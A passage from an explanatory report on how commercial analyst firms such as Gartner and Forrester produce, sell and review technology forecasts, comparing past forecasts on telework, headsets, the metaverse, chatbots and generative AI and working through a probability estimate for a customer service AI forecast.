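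Mora-López and colleagues call their study exploratory, and its indicators do not measure expectations directly. Gartner also did not claim that investment was falling. 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* quotes a passage from Gartner's June 2024 report that put generative AI past its peak and also said AI investment had "reached a new high". A speaker in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* credits investment with moving AI along the curve faster. But Linden and Fenn included struggling suppliers and cheap shares in their description of the trough, so the study is a reasonable test of their version.

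The researchers suggest that a free tool aimed at individuals may skip some phases. Linden and Fenn had similarly written that fast technologies bypass both the peak and the trough. They listed the signs of a fast technology as high value, ease of use, several strong suppliers, no need for new infrastructure and a rapid move from consumers to companies. ChatGPT had most of these in 2023, but it spread with more fanfare than they expected of fast technologies.

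Two studies of social media posts show how loosely people can apply the hype cycle. In one, Truong scored the tone of tweets about generative AI during ChatGPT's first 100 days, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average rose to about 0.37 around day 30, fell to 0.24 a month later and settled near 0.27. Truong concluded that this confirmed the hype cycle. But the fall was only 0.13 on a scale spanning two points, and the tone stayed positive even in the supposed trough. The 100 days ended in March 2023, so if Truong is right, generative AI had already reached its plateau months before Gartner placed it at the peak.

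Anna Brattström and Hassan Hamadi studied 200,000 posts on the same platform from ChatGPT's first five months and reached the opposite conclusion. The University of St Andrews' *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026) reports that they found "an unusual event" that did not follow the pattern of hype. Because anyone could try ChatGPT, users corrected one another's wilder predictions without losing interest. The two studies could disagree on such similar material because Gartner has never specified how far expectations must fall, or for how long, to count as a trough.

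### Disappointed managers and growing use

Gartner's case for the trough rests largely on managers' opinions. The average company spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, yet fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025). This evidence is weaker than it seems because the AI leaders were reporting someone else's opinion, and without a figure from an earlier year nobody can tell whether satisfaction had fallen. Some managers also lack the information to judge, as Gartner found that roughly 11% of organisations did not know what their own function spent on AI in 2025.

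Still, managers can be disappointed while use keeps growing, because disappointment depends on what they expected. Suppose a company pays $360 a year to give an AI assistant to an employee who costs $60,000 a year. If the assistant saves 3% of the employee's time, it is worth up to $1,800 a year, five times its price. A chief executive who expected it to save 20% will be disappointed but should still renew the contract. Also, the people who use a tool are often not the ones who judge its returns.

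In July 2025, Gartner announced that generative AI for procurement, the buying of supplies, had entered the trough. It also said the technology was saving money and making buying more efficient, although many organisations had uneven returns (Gartner, 2025). It expects at least half of generative AI projects to exceed their budgets through 2028, even as assistants approach the plateau.

This defence keeps the trough valid as a description of managers' mood, but it makes the curve much less useful as a forecast. Linden and Fenn put adoption in the trough below 5%, so a company could expect few competitors to be using the technology. If a technology can be in the trough while two-fifths of workers use it, a company cannot infer anything about its competitors from that placing. The same problem affects the peak, where Linden and Fenn expected almost no adoption. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype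 Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* places AI agents there even though 17% of organisations have already deployed them.

### What the model is good for

As general advice, the hype cycle is sensible. Linden and Fenn's main lesson was that companies should not buy a technology because it is fashionable or dismiss it because it has gone out of fashion. They advised even adventurous companies to adopt a technology before the trough only if it matters to their strategy. They also called the model a "useful educational tool" and told clients that methods that rate opportunities against one another work better for deciding what to buy.

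Readers can use the same chart to support opposite conclusions. 404 Media took Gartner's June 2024 AI report as further evidence that AI companies had promised far too much and that many investors would never see a return. An article republished by the University of South Australia (2024) used a Gartner report from the same month to argue for patience, since most generative AI technologies were supposedly two to five years from full productivity. Both readings fit the curve because it includes a fall and a recovery.

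A company that already owns a disappointing technology needs to know whether it will recover, and cannot infer this from the technology's place in the trough. The Economist's base rate suggests a 40% chance. That would have been far too pessimistic for generative AI in 2025, because few technologies in a trough have so many users. Gartner placed virtual worlds in the trough in 2013, and a 40% chance would have been too optimistic about their use for meetings.

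Linden and Fenn's own examples show how hard it is to tell whether a technology in the trough will return. In 2003 their "ghosts" included internet terminals, interactive television, networking over power lines and video on demand. They wrote that ghosts usually spend a long time in the trough before becoming obsolete or returning, often as part of another product. Netflix began streaming films in 2007, once enough homes had fast broadband, and video on demand became one of the main ways people watch television. The internet terminal, a cheap device for getting online without a computer, never returned in that form.

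## How commercial forecasts are produced, sold and reviewed

Gartner still sells the hype cycle three decades after introducing it, even though many technologies do not follow the curve. Clients evidently buy it for reasons other than its accuracy.

### What clients pay for

Analyst firms live mainly on subscriptions. A client pays in advance, often for several years, to read the firm's research and talk to its analysts. Gartner's *2025 Annual Report* and Daily Research News' *Forrester Shrinkage Continues* give the two companies' revenue for 2025:

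| Source of revenue, 2025 | Gartner | Forrester |
|---|---|---|
| Research and advice | $5,073 million | $295.6 million |
| Consulting | $552 million | $88.2 million |
| Events | $645 million | $13.1 million |
| Other | $227 million | None |
| Total | $6,497 million | $396.9 million |

At the end of 2025 Gartner had 13,300 client organisations, with contracts worth $5.2 billion a year, or about $390,000 each. The total contract value had reached $5.3 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Griffin (2026). The average Forrester client was worth $160,000. Forrester's revenue fell 8.2% in 2025 and, according to its regulatory filings, a further 7.9% in the first half of 2026.

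Clients get much more than predictions for this money, including help with choosing suppliers, comparing costs and planning projects. A company may renew its subscription because an analyst saved it money on a software contract, even if the predictions on the latest autumn list failed. In its 2024 *Form 10-K*, a yearly filing for investors, Gartner warns that demand may decline if people consider its research wrong or not independent. Gartner also reports that it kept 84% of its research clients in both 2023 and 2024, but that rate covers the whole service, so it doesn't show whether clients mind failed forecasts.

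Analyst firms also sell to the companies that make the technology. Gartner said in its letter to shareholders for 2024 that technology vendors accounted for a little under a quarter of its contract value, roughly $1.2 billion a year. It advises vendors on which products to develop and how to price them. Forrester has told its shareholders that it sells first to companies that use technology and only second to vendors. Analyst firms also sell reprints, which are licences that let a vendor give a favourable report to potential customers. Neither Gartner nor Forrester lists reprints separately in its main revenue figures.

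### Motive and bias

Analyst firms profit when their clients face change. Gartner told shareholders that AI "creates a long-term growth runway", because executives would need guidance for many years. Consultancies have a more direct interest, since they charge companies for help with the changes their free reports describe. McKinsey's estimate of what automation could be worth, for example, depends on companies redesigning their workflows, work that McKinsey sells.

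*Industry Analysts* (Williams and Pollock, 2015) quotes a Gartner analyst who doubted that consultancies could give independent advice, because they have to keep a large staff busy. The analyst had an interest in saying so, since independence is one of Gartner's selling points. Another Gartner analyst described the big consultancies as clients that got most of the research they needed from Gartner. When a consultancy and an analyst firm agree about the future, they may therefore be repeating a single opinion.

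A commercial motive does not prove that a forecast is biased. The US Department of Transportation's 1993 telework forecast was far too high, although the department had no telework products to sell. Gartner stands to gain from interest in AI, but its February 2026 forecast of spending on data centre systems was about a quarter too low. Gartner can also gain from bad news about technology. A prediction that companies will cancel 40% of their AI agent projects sells advice at least as well as a prediction that the projects will succeed, while a forecast that little will change is probably harder to sell than either.

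To show bias, a researcher would have to compare forecasts of the same quantity by firms with and without a stake in it, or check whether a firm's errors are larger for technologies whose makers are important clients. Nobody seems to have done this for workplace technology. The nearest example is the telework forecasts of 2020 and 2021, though one comparison is not enough to establish a pattern. Upwork, which gains from remote hiring, forecast about double the actual figure, by the measure in its own survey, while a forecast by three academic economists was nearly right.

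Money can also affect which forecasts get written. Gartner uses an AI system to analyse what clients search for and ask about, and its analysts then write on the most popular subjects. Gartner now has more than 6,000 documents on AI. This is a sensible way to serve clients, but it produces the most forecasts about whatever is in fashion. If Gartner had used the system in early 2022, its analysts would presumably have written about the metaverse. Readers would then have seen many forecasts about one overrated technology and few about duller ones, even if every analyst had been honest.

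### Independence and internal review

Gartner bases its claim to independence largely on its number of clients. The average client accounts for less than 0.01% of its contract value, so Gartner can anger a supplier without losing much revenue. This argument is good for rankings, which please some suppliers and hurt others. It is weaker for forecasts of market growth, because a high forecast suits every supplier in that market.

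Gartner also points to its review process. An analyst told Pollock and Williams that it took 42 days to publish a piece of research. Two colleagues reviewed it first, then the person who led research in that area, then a team manager. As many as 17 people might review something important and controversial. The analyst called the process "pseudo-academic". Unlike an academic journal, Gartner uses only its own staff as reviewers.

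Forrester's process sounds looser. Its analyst Renee Murphy told Tech Monitor that analysts making a prediction are "pretty much left alone". She also thought that groups forecast better than individuals, especially when they include people who know little about the subject.

Internal reviewers can catch weak evidence, but they can't know whether a predicted event will happen. They could at least check that the prediction is clear enough to be judged later. For example, when Gartner predicted that 30% of organisations would have products "ready for metaverse", its reviewers could have asked what that phrase meant. Gartner's reviewers either do not ask such questions or do not insist on an answer.

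### The lawsuits

Two software companies have sued Gartner over the Magic Quadrant, a chart that rates the suppliers in a market. Gartner scores each supplier on its "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute", then places it in one of four boxes as a leader, challenger, visionary or niche player. The ratings are partly forecasts, because they cover how a supplier is likely to perform in future.

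ZL Technologies, which sells software for archiving email, sued Gartner in May 2009 for repeatedly calling it a niche player. ZL sought $132 million in damages, according to Daily Research News' *Judge Rules for Gartner in Damages Case* (2009). Research Live (2010) reports that ZL argued buyers would read the label as a warning against its products. Judge Jeremy Fogel dismissed the case in 2009, let ZL amend part of its complaint, and dismissed the case again in 2010. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in May 2011.

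Gartner argued that its rating was an opinion and that the US constitution protects opinions. Fogel agreed that the report's general tenor made clear that Gartner was not stating an objective fact. ZL had also attacked Gartner's description of its research as "independent and objective". The court treated this description as puffery, the legal term for a boast too vague to count as a factual claim, according to the law professor Tushnet (2009) in *software ranking mere opinion not fact*. ZL replied that companies expected more from Gartner than opinions without a basis in fact, according to Research Live's *ZL calls Gartner stance on libel suit ‘misleading’*.

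NetScout, which makes tools for monitoring computer networks, sued Gartner in Connecticut in 2014 after the firm rated it a challenger instead of a leader. NetScout alleged that suppliers had to buy Gartner's services to get good ratings, which Gartner denied. The Connecticut Supreme Court ruled for Gartner in 2020, again because the disputed statements were opinions.

The rulings suggest that an analyst firm runs little legal risk when an honest forecast fails, since a statement about the future is even harder than a rating to prove false on the day it appears. Neither ruling is evidence of whether the ratings were accurate. Gartner still describes its advice as objective. This does not contradict its defence in court, because an opinion can rest on careful research, but clients should not take the word "objective" as a guarantee.

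### What Gartner defends and what it lets go

The best description of how Gartner treats its own claims comes from Neil Pollock and Robin Williams of the University of Edinburgh. They observed Gartner wherever they could get access, including at conferences and inside an English council that was buying software. They concluded that Gartner makes three kinds of claim about the future and takes very different amounts of care over them:

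| Kind of claim | Example | How Gartner treats it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market category | Which products count as customer relationship software | Changes it slowly and expects suppliers to fit | Strong and lasting |
| Supplier rating | The Magic Quadrant | Defends the result and the method | Strong but disputed |
| "Vision let loose" | Distance learning will be mainstream on 80% of campuses | Announces it and moves on | Usually brief |

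The council's purchase shows how much a category can matter. Its staff favoured a young company that Pollock and Williams call NewVendor, and asked Gartner about it. Gartner's analysts had never heard of NewVendor and advised against buying from it. NewVendor said it was unknown because Gartner had no category for what it sold. A second Gartner analyst then met the company, was impressed, and told the council not to give too much weight to how little known it was. By then some of the council's staff had lost confidence, and the council soon dropped NewVendor.

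Gartner defends its ratings in a similar way. Pollock and Williams watched an analyst argue with a supplier's customer about the supplier's failings, using complaints the analyst had collected from other customers. An employee of the supplier wrote in an email that the company had refuted every sentence of the analyst's assessment, which only seemed to make the analyst more negative. Analysts have good reason to be careful, because a poor rating can reduce a supplier's sales and the supplier may sue.

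Predictions about the wider future received much gentler treatment. At the conference session where an analyst reinterpreted the failed prediction about distance learning, the next prediction was that Western Governors University, an online university created by a group of US state governors, would dramatically affect higher education. The audience laughed at the name. The analyst conceded that the university had not done much, but said it had succeeded by making other universities think about technology. The audience also laughed at a prediction that technology would save money. The analyst replied that it sometimes did, but that technology departments got no credit for the savings.

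Nobody in the audience seemed to mind, and Pollock and Williams concluded that such a failed prediction does not appear to damage an analyst firm's reputation. Their evidence is one good-humoured session, in which the analyst chose the predictions and the audience had come to hear a familiar speaker. Clients who had lost money on a prediction might have reacted differently. The session also illustrates a drawback of dropping predictions that may only be early. Western Governors University has since become one of the largest universities in the United States. The analyst could have said that the prediction was early and explained why, but reinterpreted it as a success of another kind.

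Gartner's yearly lists of predictions are well described as visions let loose. The description fits product and spending forecasts less well, because IDC and Gartner revise them several times a year and publish the actual figures. Those revisions make it possible to calculate how far IDC's headset forecasts missed.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Pollock and Williams also ask whether forecasts can help bring about what they predict. The standard example is Moore's law. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep multiplying at a steady rate. The prediction came true partly because chipmakers used it as a schedule. They believed it, expected their rivals to keep pace, and paid for the research needed to do the same.

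Analyst firms can have a similar effect. Christopher May, who reviewed Pollock and Williams's 2016 book for the LSE Business Review, heard university colleagues cite Gartner's suggestions so often that May at first thought Gartner was a member of staff. If enough buyers consider only suppliers that Gartner rates highly, those suppliers will sell more and have more to spend on their products, which makes the high ratings look justified.

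Pollock and Williams warn that belief alone does not make a forecast come true. If it did, any forecast, however arbitrary, could come true once sufficiently trusted people repeated it. They borrow a distinction from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied mathematical models in financial markets. When traders used these models, some made no noticeable difference, some made the market behave more as the model described, and some made it behave less that way. A forecast can likewise defeat itself. If Gartner warns that companies will abandon many AI projects, companies may choose projects more carefully and so abandon fewer.

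The failed forecasts about headsets and the metaverse suggest that a forecast is most likely to fulfil itself when the people it persuades control the result. Moore's law depended mainly on chipmakers, who believed in it. Meta believed in virtual offices and invested in them for years, but it could not make office workers wear headsets to meetings. Gartner's prediction that 40% of business applications would include AI agents by the end of 2026 may be self-fulfilling, because software companies decide what goes into their products and many of them are Gartner's clients. If it comes true, that will be only weak evidence that Gartner can foresee what customers want.

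### Firms that score themselves

Forrester reviews its predictions every year and publishes some of the results. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* (2025) lists four hits and two misses:

| Prediction for 2025 | Forrester's verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok neither banned nor sold in the US | Hit | Right, but only by about three weeks, as the deal closed in January 2026 |
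| Three in four companies that build ambitious AI agent systems on their own fail | Hit | No count of failures |
| Starlink doubles its subscribers to 6 million | Hit | Passed 6 million by June |
| Fewer than 20% of companies bet on products that sell themselves, for example through free trials | Hit | 13% in Forrester's own survey, down from 25% |
| 30% more technology chiefs at large firms take charge of the chief data officer | Miss | The share fell |
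| Big cloud companies miss their emissions goals, but improve | Miss | They missed the goals and did not improve |

The review has merits. Forrester explains why it was wrong about data officers, and it counts the emissions prediction as a miss although half of it was right. The Starlink prediction is clear and came true early. It was also fairly easy, since Starlink had doubled its subscribers the year before and simply assuming that growth would continue gives the same answer.

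The verdict on AI agents has the weakest support. Forrester observed that most agents in use ran on suppliers' platforms, but that does not show how many companies tried to build their own and failed. It then cited the claim that 95% of organisations saw no return from generative AI, and estimated that agents were "in the same ballpark". That claim covers companies that bought tools as well as those that built them, so it cannot show that building is riskier than buying. The verdict therefore depends on an estimate by Forrester, which also made the prediction.

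Forrester published the review before the end of October, with two months of the year left, and described it as covering only "some of" the hits and misses. It did not say how many predictions it had made, so four hits out of six are almost no guide to its overall accuracy. If it had made 50 predictions, for example, its success rate could be anywhere from 8%, if all the others failed, to 96%, if they all came true.

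Campbell (2015), the head of Nucleus Research, a smaller analyst firm, wrote in *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge* that the firm had made 120 predictions over 12 years and that 94.2%, or 113, had been accurate. Campbell had never seen a track record from Gartner, IDC or Forrester, and challenged Gartner and other analyst firms to publish their own rates. The challenge was fair, but Campbell did not list the 120 predictions in the article, explain what counted as accurate or say who judged them.

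Even if all 113 verdicts are sound, Nucleus might have chosen safe predictions. Someone who made 120 independent predictions, each with a 90% chance of coming true, would expect to get 108 right and would have about an 8% chance of getting at least 113. Nucleus may have forecast much harder things than that, but readers cannot judge how hard they were without the list.

Neither Gartner nor IDC appears to have published a complete scoring of its own predictions. DevX's *Hey Gartner, Where's Your Dog Food?* complains that analyst firms rarely compare their old predictions with what happened, although they tell clients to use data this way. It also calls the predictions "random shots in the dark", but no one can know that without scoring them.

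Forecasting firms have little commercial reason to be the first to score their predictions by strict rules. A firm that did so and honestly reported 60% accuracy would look worse than a rival that reported 94.2% under its own rules. An outside scorer would avoid this problem by applying the same rules to every firm. The scorer could start with the free press releases, though many predictions appear only in reports for clients.

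### Whether readers know better

Defenders say that such predictions are meant to make managers think about the future, and that readers know this. Pollock and Williams partly support this argument, describing visions released as provocations to attract interest. Williams and Pollock add that Gartner's expertise is judged mainly by whether clients find it useful and renew their subscriptions, and less by whether it remains true. By that standard, a prediction that leads a company to plan for AI succeeds even if the number was wrong.

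Many readers are cautious. Pollock and Williams, in *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*, found that Gartner's clients joked about possible flaws in the Magic Quadrant but used it anyway. The three technology chiefs who spoke to Tech Monitor all preferred other sources, usually their peers. One said predictions were useful background but never specific enough to the company. Forrester's Murphy agreed that no technology chief should rely on predictions alone.

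But these readers are experienced buyers, and a handful of interviews cannot show what most clients think. The predictions also reach a much wider audience. Software sellers, for example, repeated Gartner's 85% claim about customer service for years. Greg Morley of United Living, who gives analyst reports little weight, told Tech Monitor that a prediction occasionally helps support a business case for a project. So even a sceptical manager may use a forecast to persuade a finance director who does not know how Gartner arrived at it.

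The defence also does not justify the use of exact numbers in the predictions. Gartner gave clients a single percentage and a date, but it could have started a discussion about virtual worlds by asking what they would do if a tenth, or half, of their customers spent an hour a day in one.

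## What the cases share and how much weight to give a commercial AI forecast

Readers can compare a new forecast with old ones, even though they usually can't see how the analyst chose the number. Most well-known forecasts about telework, headsets, the metaverse, chatbots and job losses were too high or impossible to check, while many about generative AI were too low.

### Six cases side by side

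| Case | Typical error | Horizon | What forecasters misjudged | What moved adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telework | Up to 5 times too high before 2020; mostly closer afterwards | About 10 years before 2020, up to 5 since | How many workers and managers would choose it | The pandemic |
| VR headsets | About 9 times too high | 3–5 years | How many people would want one | Cheap headsets during lockdowns, but only briefly |
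| Metaverse | At least 11 times too high | 4 years | Whether avatars were better than video calls | Games on phones and computers |
| Chatbots | Mostly too high; about 2 times for savings | 2–9 years | Whether customers would start with a chatbot | General AI tools, used instead of company chatbots |
| Automation and jobs | Too high, or impossible to check | 2–11 years | How many automated tasks add up to a lost job | No sudden change so far |
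| Generative AI | Too low for abilities and data centre spending; too high for early productivity gains | 1–3 years | How fast the technology would improve | Cheap tools that run on existing devices |

The headset figure is the geometric mean of the ratios for IDC's nine long-range forecasts. Adoption rose fastest when a product worked on devices people already owned, or when an outside event forced them to use it.

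### Four quantities in one forecast

Forecasts about workplace technology often mix four things: what the technology can do, whether firms buy it, whether people use it, and how it affects output or jobs. These can differ widely, as they did in customer service in early 2026.

An analyst could honestly describe the market for AI in customer service as two-thirds automated or as barely started, depending on which figures they used. The software company Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin, which resolved an average of 67% of conversations without a person, according to the company's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026). In Salesforce's *State of Service*, a survey of 3,075 service professionals, 66% said their organisations used AI agents, up from 39% a year earlier. Gartner found that only 7% of customers had used a company chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service contact, and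 that only 24% of service leaders could show positive financial returns from AI.

Forecasts have done differently on each quantity:

- **What the technology can do.** Futurists were often too optimistic about lifelike virtual reality, but forecasters have mostly underestimated AI in recent years.
- **Whether firms buy it.** The record is mixed. IDC greatly overestimated headset sales to businesses, while Gartner's forecast of data centre spending was too low. Firms have predicted their own use of AI well, but only six months ahead.
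- **Whether people use it.** This is where the largest overestimates are, including those for telework before 2020 and the metaverse.
- **What it changes.** Forecasts of job losses were too high where anyone could check them, and most companies have not had the productivity gains that early adopters reported.

Spending on AI can rise quickly without broad adoption following. Gartner (2026) reports that customer service leaders increased their AI spending by 38% while their overall budgets grew by 2%. It also reports that, across all kinds of work, only 22% of organisations had extended AI to several business units or adopted an "AI-first approach".

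Small errors also multiply when a forecast passes through several of these steps. Suppose a forecaster assumes that 80% of firms will buy a tool, 80% of their staff will use it and 80% of those users will save time. If the true share is 50% at each step, the forecaster predicts that 51% of staff will save time, but only 12.5% do. The forecast is about four times too high, although each assumption was only 1.6 times too high.

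### Explanations and the cases that do not fit them

Inadequate technology can explain why some forecasts were too high, such as those for headsets and older chatbots, but not all of them. Among customers who started with self-service in 2023, 45% told Gartner that the company did not understand what they were trying to do. But telework stayed rare for years after the equipment was adequate, and customers used company chatbots no more in 2026 than in 2022, although AI models had improved greatly. Gartner's Eric Keller blamed disappointing results less on technical limits than on a mismatch with customers' expectations. These two causes overlap, since many company chatbots can only answer questions, while 58% of customers who use generative AI have had it complete a task for them.

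A chatbot's quality only partly explains whether customers would use it again. In the survey behind BizTechReports' *Only 8% of Customers Used a Chatbot*, the best predictor was the chatbot's ability to move the issue forward, which explained only 18% of the variation in customers' answers.

An explanation based on habits and management fits the history of telework better than any other case. It doesn't explain why consumers, who didn't need a manager's approval, also lost interest in headsets, or why 41% of US workers were using generative AI at work about three years after ChatGPT appeared, in companies with much the same managers as before.

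Loose definitions help explain why so many forecasts can't be judged right or wrong, and why readers expected more than the forecaster had claimed. But they can't explain why IDC's forecasts of headset shipments were up to 19 times too high, because IDC counted the shipments itself.

Commercial incentives probably affected some forecasts, but forecasters with nothing to sell were also badly wrong. Superforecasters underestimated AI more than the heads of AI companies overestimated it.

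The remaining explanation is that forecasters extended a high growth rate from a tiny base. IDC's headset forecasts fit this well, but early telework forecasters mostly counted suitable jobs instead of extending growth. Rapid growth from a small base is unusual, but a reader can't rule it out, because the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from almost nothing to $100 billion a year.

Salomon criticised the telework forecasts for concentrating on the technology and giving too little thought to why people would choose it, and this criticism fits most of the cases. Generative AI was an easy choice because it was cheap, ran on ordinary computers and was useful to one person even if nobody else had it, whereas a virtual office was useful only if colleagues joined in. Six famous cases, examined after the fact, are weak support for this explanation, so it is better used as a question to ask about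 a new forecast than as a rule.

### Why a fixed discount fails

One possible rule, based on the headset forecasts, is to divide every bold forecast by nine. That would have brought all nine of IDC's long-range forecasts to within about a factor of two of the outcome, but the divisor comes from the same data. Gartner's metaverse forecast is a fairer test, and the rule does well there too. It reduces the forecast from 25% of people to 2.8%, compared with at most 2.2% on Roblox and Fortnite.

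The same rule fails badly for AI:

| Forecast for 2026 | Original | Divided by nine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Spending on data centre systems (Gartner, February) | $653 billion | $73 billion | About $878 billion |
| Score on FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% | 4% | 94% by September |

Discounting only forecasts of adoption, and not those of ability, would work better but still not well enough, because the first two rows are forecasts of sales.

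Raising every AI forecast would also be a mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes experts repeatedly underestimating AI between 2021 and 2024, but the 2025 forecasts in a survey scored by Epoch AI were much closer. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecasts were too low by 13 points on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and by 20 points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. A sensible correction for AI is therefore to widen the range of possible outcomes, mostly upwards, rather than multiply the central forecast by a fixed number.

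### A procedure for readers

1. Rewrite the forecast so that anyone could check it.
2. Find today's level of exactly the quantity it describes.
3. Calculate the yearly growth the forecast requires and compare it with growth so far.
4. List similar forecasts whose dates have passed and count how many were right.
5. Look for forecasts by people who gain nothing from the answer.
6. Allow for AI improving faster than its recent trend, and ask how much of the outcome depends on ability and how much on people's choices.
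7. Write down a probability and a date for checking it.

The fourth step is to find a base rate, which Open Philanthropy notes is often the best place to start a forecast. A few sets of AI forecasts now make this possible. The yearly State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions, each for the following 12 months, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% were fully right. Because the report chose and graded its own predictions and looked only a year ahead, 48% is probably too high a starting point for a bold commercial forecast several years ahead.

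Comparison cases are hard to choose well because a reader can always find one that supports a favourite conclusion. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* describes a way to limit this. An organiser asks at least five experts to list similar past situations, rate how similar each is to the new one, and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the new situation. The organiser then derives the forecast using a rule fixed beforehand, such as adopting the outcome of the most similar case. One person can do a rough version by writing down the comparison cases before looking up how they turned out.

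Combining forecasts also helps. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) summarises research in which the pooled predictions of many people often beat experts, and a small number of superforecasters beat the pool. AI has been a partial exception. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran on AI test scores for 2022 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated the scores by the most, while Steinhardt and the pooled forecast on Metaculus did best. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, however, reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. Since it is unclear which group to trust, averaging several is safer than choosing one. Averaging cannot remove an error that all of them share, so the National Academies' chapter recommends using different methods as well as different people.

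### How far a striking forecast should move a reader

A forecast is evidence only to the extent that its source is more likely to publish it if it will come true than if it won't. Suppose an analyst firm has 100 striking claims it could publish, and 10 of them will come true. Its analysts have some insight, so they publish three of the 10 true claims (30%) and 18 of the 90 false ones (20%). Readers see 21 forecasts, of which three, or 14%, are right. By Bayes' rule:

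odds after = odds before × (chance of publishing if true ÷ chance of publishing if false)

odds after = 1/9 × (0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 1/6, or a probability of 14%

Publication has raised the probability that a claim is true from 10% to 14%. If the firm published only three of the 90 false claims, the probability would rise to 50%. These numbers are invented, because no analyst firm publishes the claims it rejected. But they show that a source with real expertise can change a reader's mind very little if it chooses what to publish mainly to attract attention.

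Repeating a forecast adds no evidence for it. If five websites copy the same press release, a reader who starts at a probability of 10% and multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each copy will wrongly reach 46%.

The ratio applies to a kind of forecast, not to a whole company. Gartner publishes its forecast of total IT spending every year, whether or not the number is striking, and its 2025 forecast was only 3% too high. That forecast deserves far more weight than an item on a list of bold predictions. The heads of AI companies also make striking claims, but Todd's scoring shows that ignoring them because they are salespeople would have been a mistake.

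A reader who starts from a base rate drawn from a firm's published forecasts should not apply this correction again, because that base rate already reflects how the firm chooses which forecasts to publish.

### Eighty percent by 2029

A reader can apply the procedure to Gartner's forecast that AI agents will resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human help by 2029. A checkable version might be that a survey of large companies' customers in December 2029 will find that AI solved at least 80% of their problems in the ten most common categories without an employee's help. The survey should count customers' own AI agents as well as the companies', since Gartner's release describes both. The predicted 30% cost saving needs a separate forecast. If reaching 80% had an even chance of producing that saving, the two together would be half as likely as reaching 80% alone.

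#### Today's level

Nobody seems to publish the share of common customer service problems that AI resolves entirely by itself, so a reader has to estimate it. Service professionals surveyed by Salesforce in 2025 thought that AI handled 30% of cases. A year later, they said that AI resolved 40% of the cases it helped with entirely by itself. Multiplying the two gives 12% of all cases. Common problems are easier than average, so 25% is a reasonable guess for them.

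#### The growth required

Percentage points are a poor measure of growth here, because adoption usually follows an S-curve that is slow near 0% and near 100%. On a standard S-curve the odds, meaning the share solved divided by the share not solved, grow at a constant rate. A share of 25% has odds of 0.33 and a share of 80% has odds of 4, so the odds must multiply by 12 in just over three years:

12^(1/3.07) ≈ 2.2 times a year

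The odds would have to triple every year if the true level today is 12%, or multiply by 1.8 every year if it is 40%.

Few measures have grown that fast. The share of issues that customers fully resolved by self-service rose from 9% in 2019 to 13% in 2020, an increase Gartner (2020) announced that November, and reached 14% in 2023, so the odds grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year. The odds for Fin grew faster, by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Intercom's *Meet Fin 2* gives an average resolution rate of 51% at that version's launch, and the rate has since risen by about a point a month. The odds that a service organisation uses AI agents did triple in the year to spring 2026, but that measures purchases rather than resolved issues. Based on these trends alone, a reader might give the forecast a 5% chance.

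#### Similar forecasts

Gartner made at least four earlier forecasts of AI or self-service taking over customer contacts that can be judged, at least roughly, on a strict reading: the 85% for 2020, and the 10% of interactions, the $80 billion saving and the 20% of contacts from machines for 2026. None looks right. A base rate of zero would be too confident after only four cases. A standard correction, Laplace's rule, adds one success and one failure:

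(0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) ≈ 17%

#### Other forecasters

No forecaster without a stake seems to have published an estimate. The closest substitute is Salesforce's 2025 survey, in which service professionals expected AI to handle 50% of cases by 2027. Extending their expected growth to the end of 2029 gives between 66% and 83% of cases, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. "Handled" may also include cases in which a person helped. The professionals may be too hopeful about customers. In 2026, 65% of those Salesforce surveyed said their customers fully trusted AI, but the research firm Metrigy found that fewer than 44% of consumers trusted it with their service needs. A reader who accepted the professionals' view of growth might still give the forecast a 40% chance.

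#### Faster progress in AI

The share of problems that AI solves is the share that customers bring to it multiplied by the share of those it can solve. At Fin's 67% success rate, AI could not solve 80% of problems even if every customer started with it. If better models could solve 95% of common problems, reaching 80% would still require 84% of customers to start with AI and not insist on a person. That is far above 7%, even after adding the fifth or so who used an outside AI tool.

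Companies could close much of this gap by having AI answer every call and message first. Customers would then have less choice, much as office workers had in 2020. Most companies that use AI with customers still let them ask for a human at any point, but customers have no reason to ask if the AI solves their problem in the first minute.

#### A probability

The three estimates are 5%, 17% and 40%. Their mean is 21%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 16%. The higher average seems the better choice because forecasters have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it, so the checkable version has about a 20% chance of coming true.

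That number depends much more on how the company defines "common" than on how precisely it does the arithmetic. Suppose a company receives 100 problems, and AI solves 90% of the 40 delivery and password queries, 75% of the 30 returns and 30% of the 30 billing disputes. That is 67.5% of the total, so the forecast fails. If the company decides that billing disputes are not common, the share rises to about 84% and the forecast succeeds with the same software and customers.

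| What "common issues" means | Latest level | Yearly growth in odds needed from then | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every issue customers have | At most 7% by company chatbots, early 2026 | 2.8 times | 5% |
| The ten most frequent categories | Perhaps 25%, December 2026 | 2.2 times | 20% |
| Issues customers call "very simple" | 36% by any self-service, December 2023 | 1.4 times | 35% |
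| Conversations handled by a leading AI agent | 67%, March 2026 | 1.2 times | 90% |

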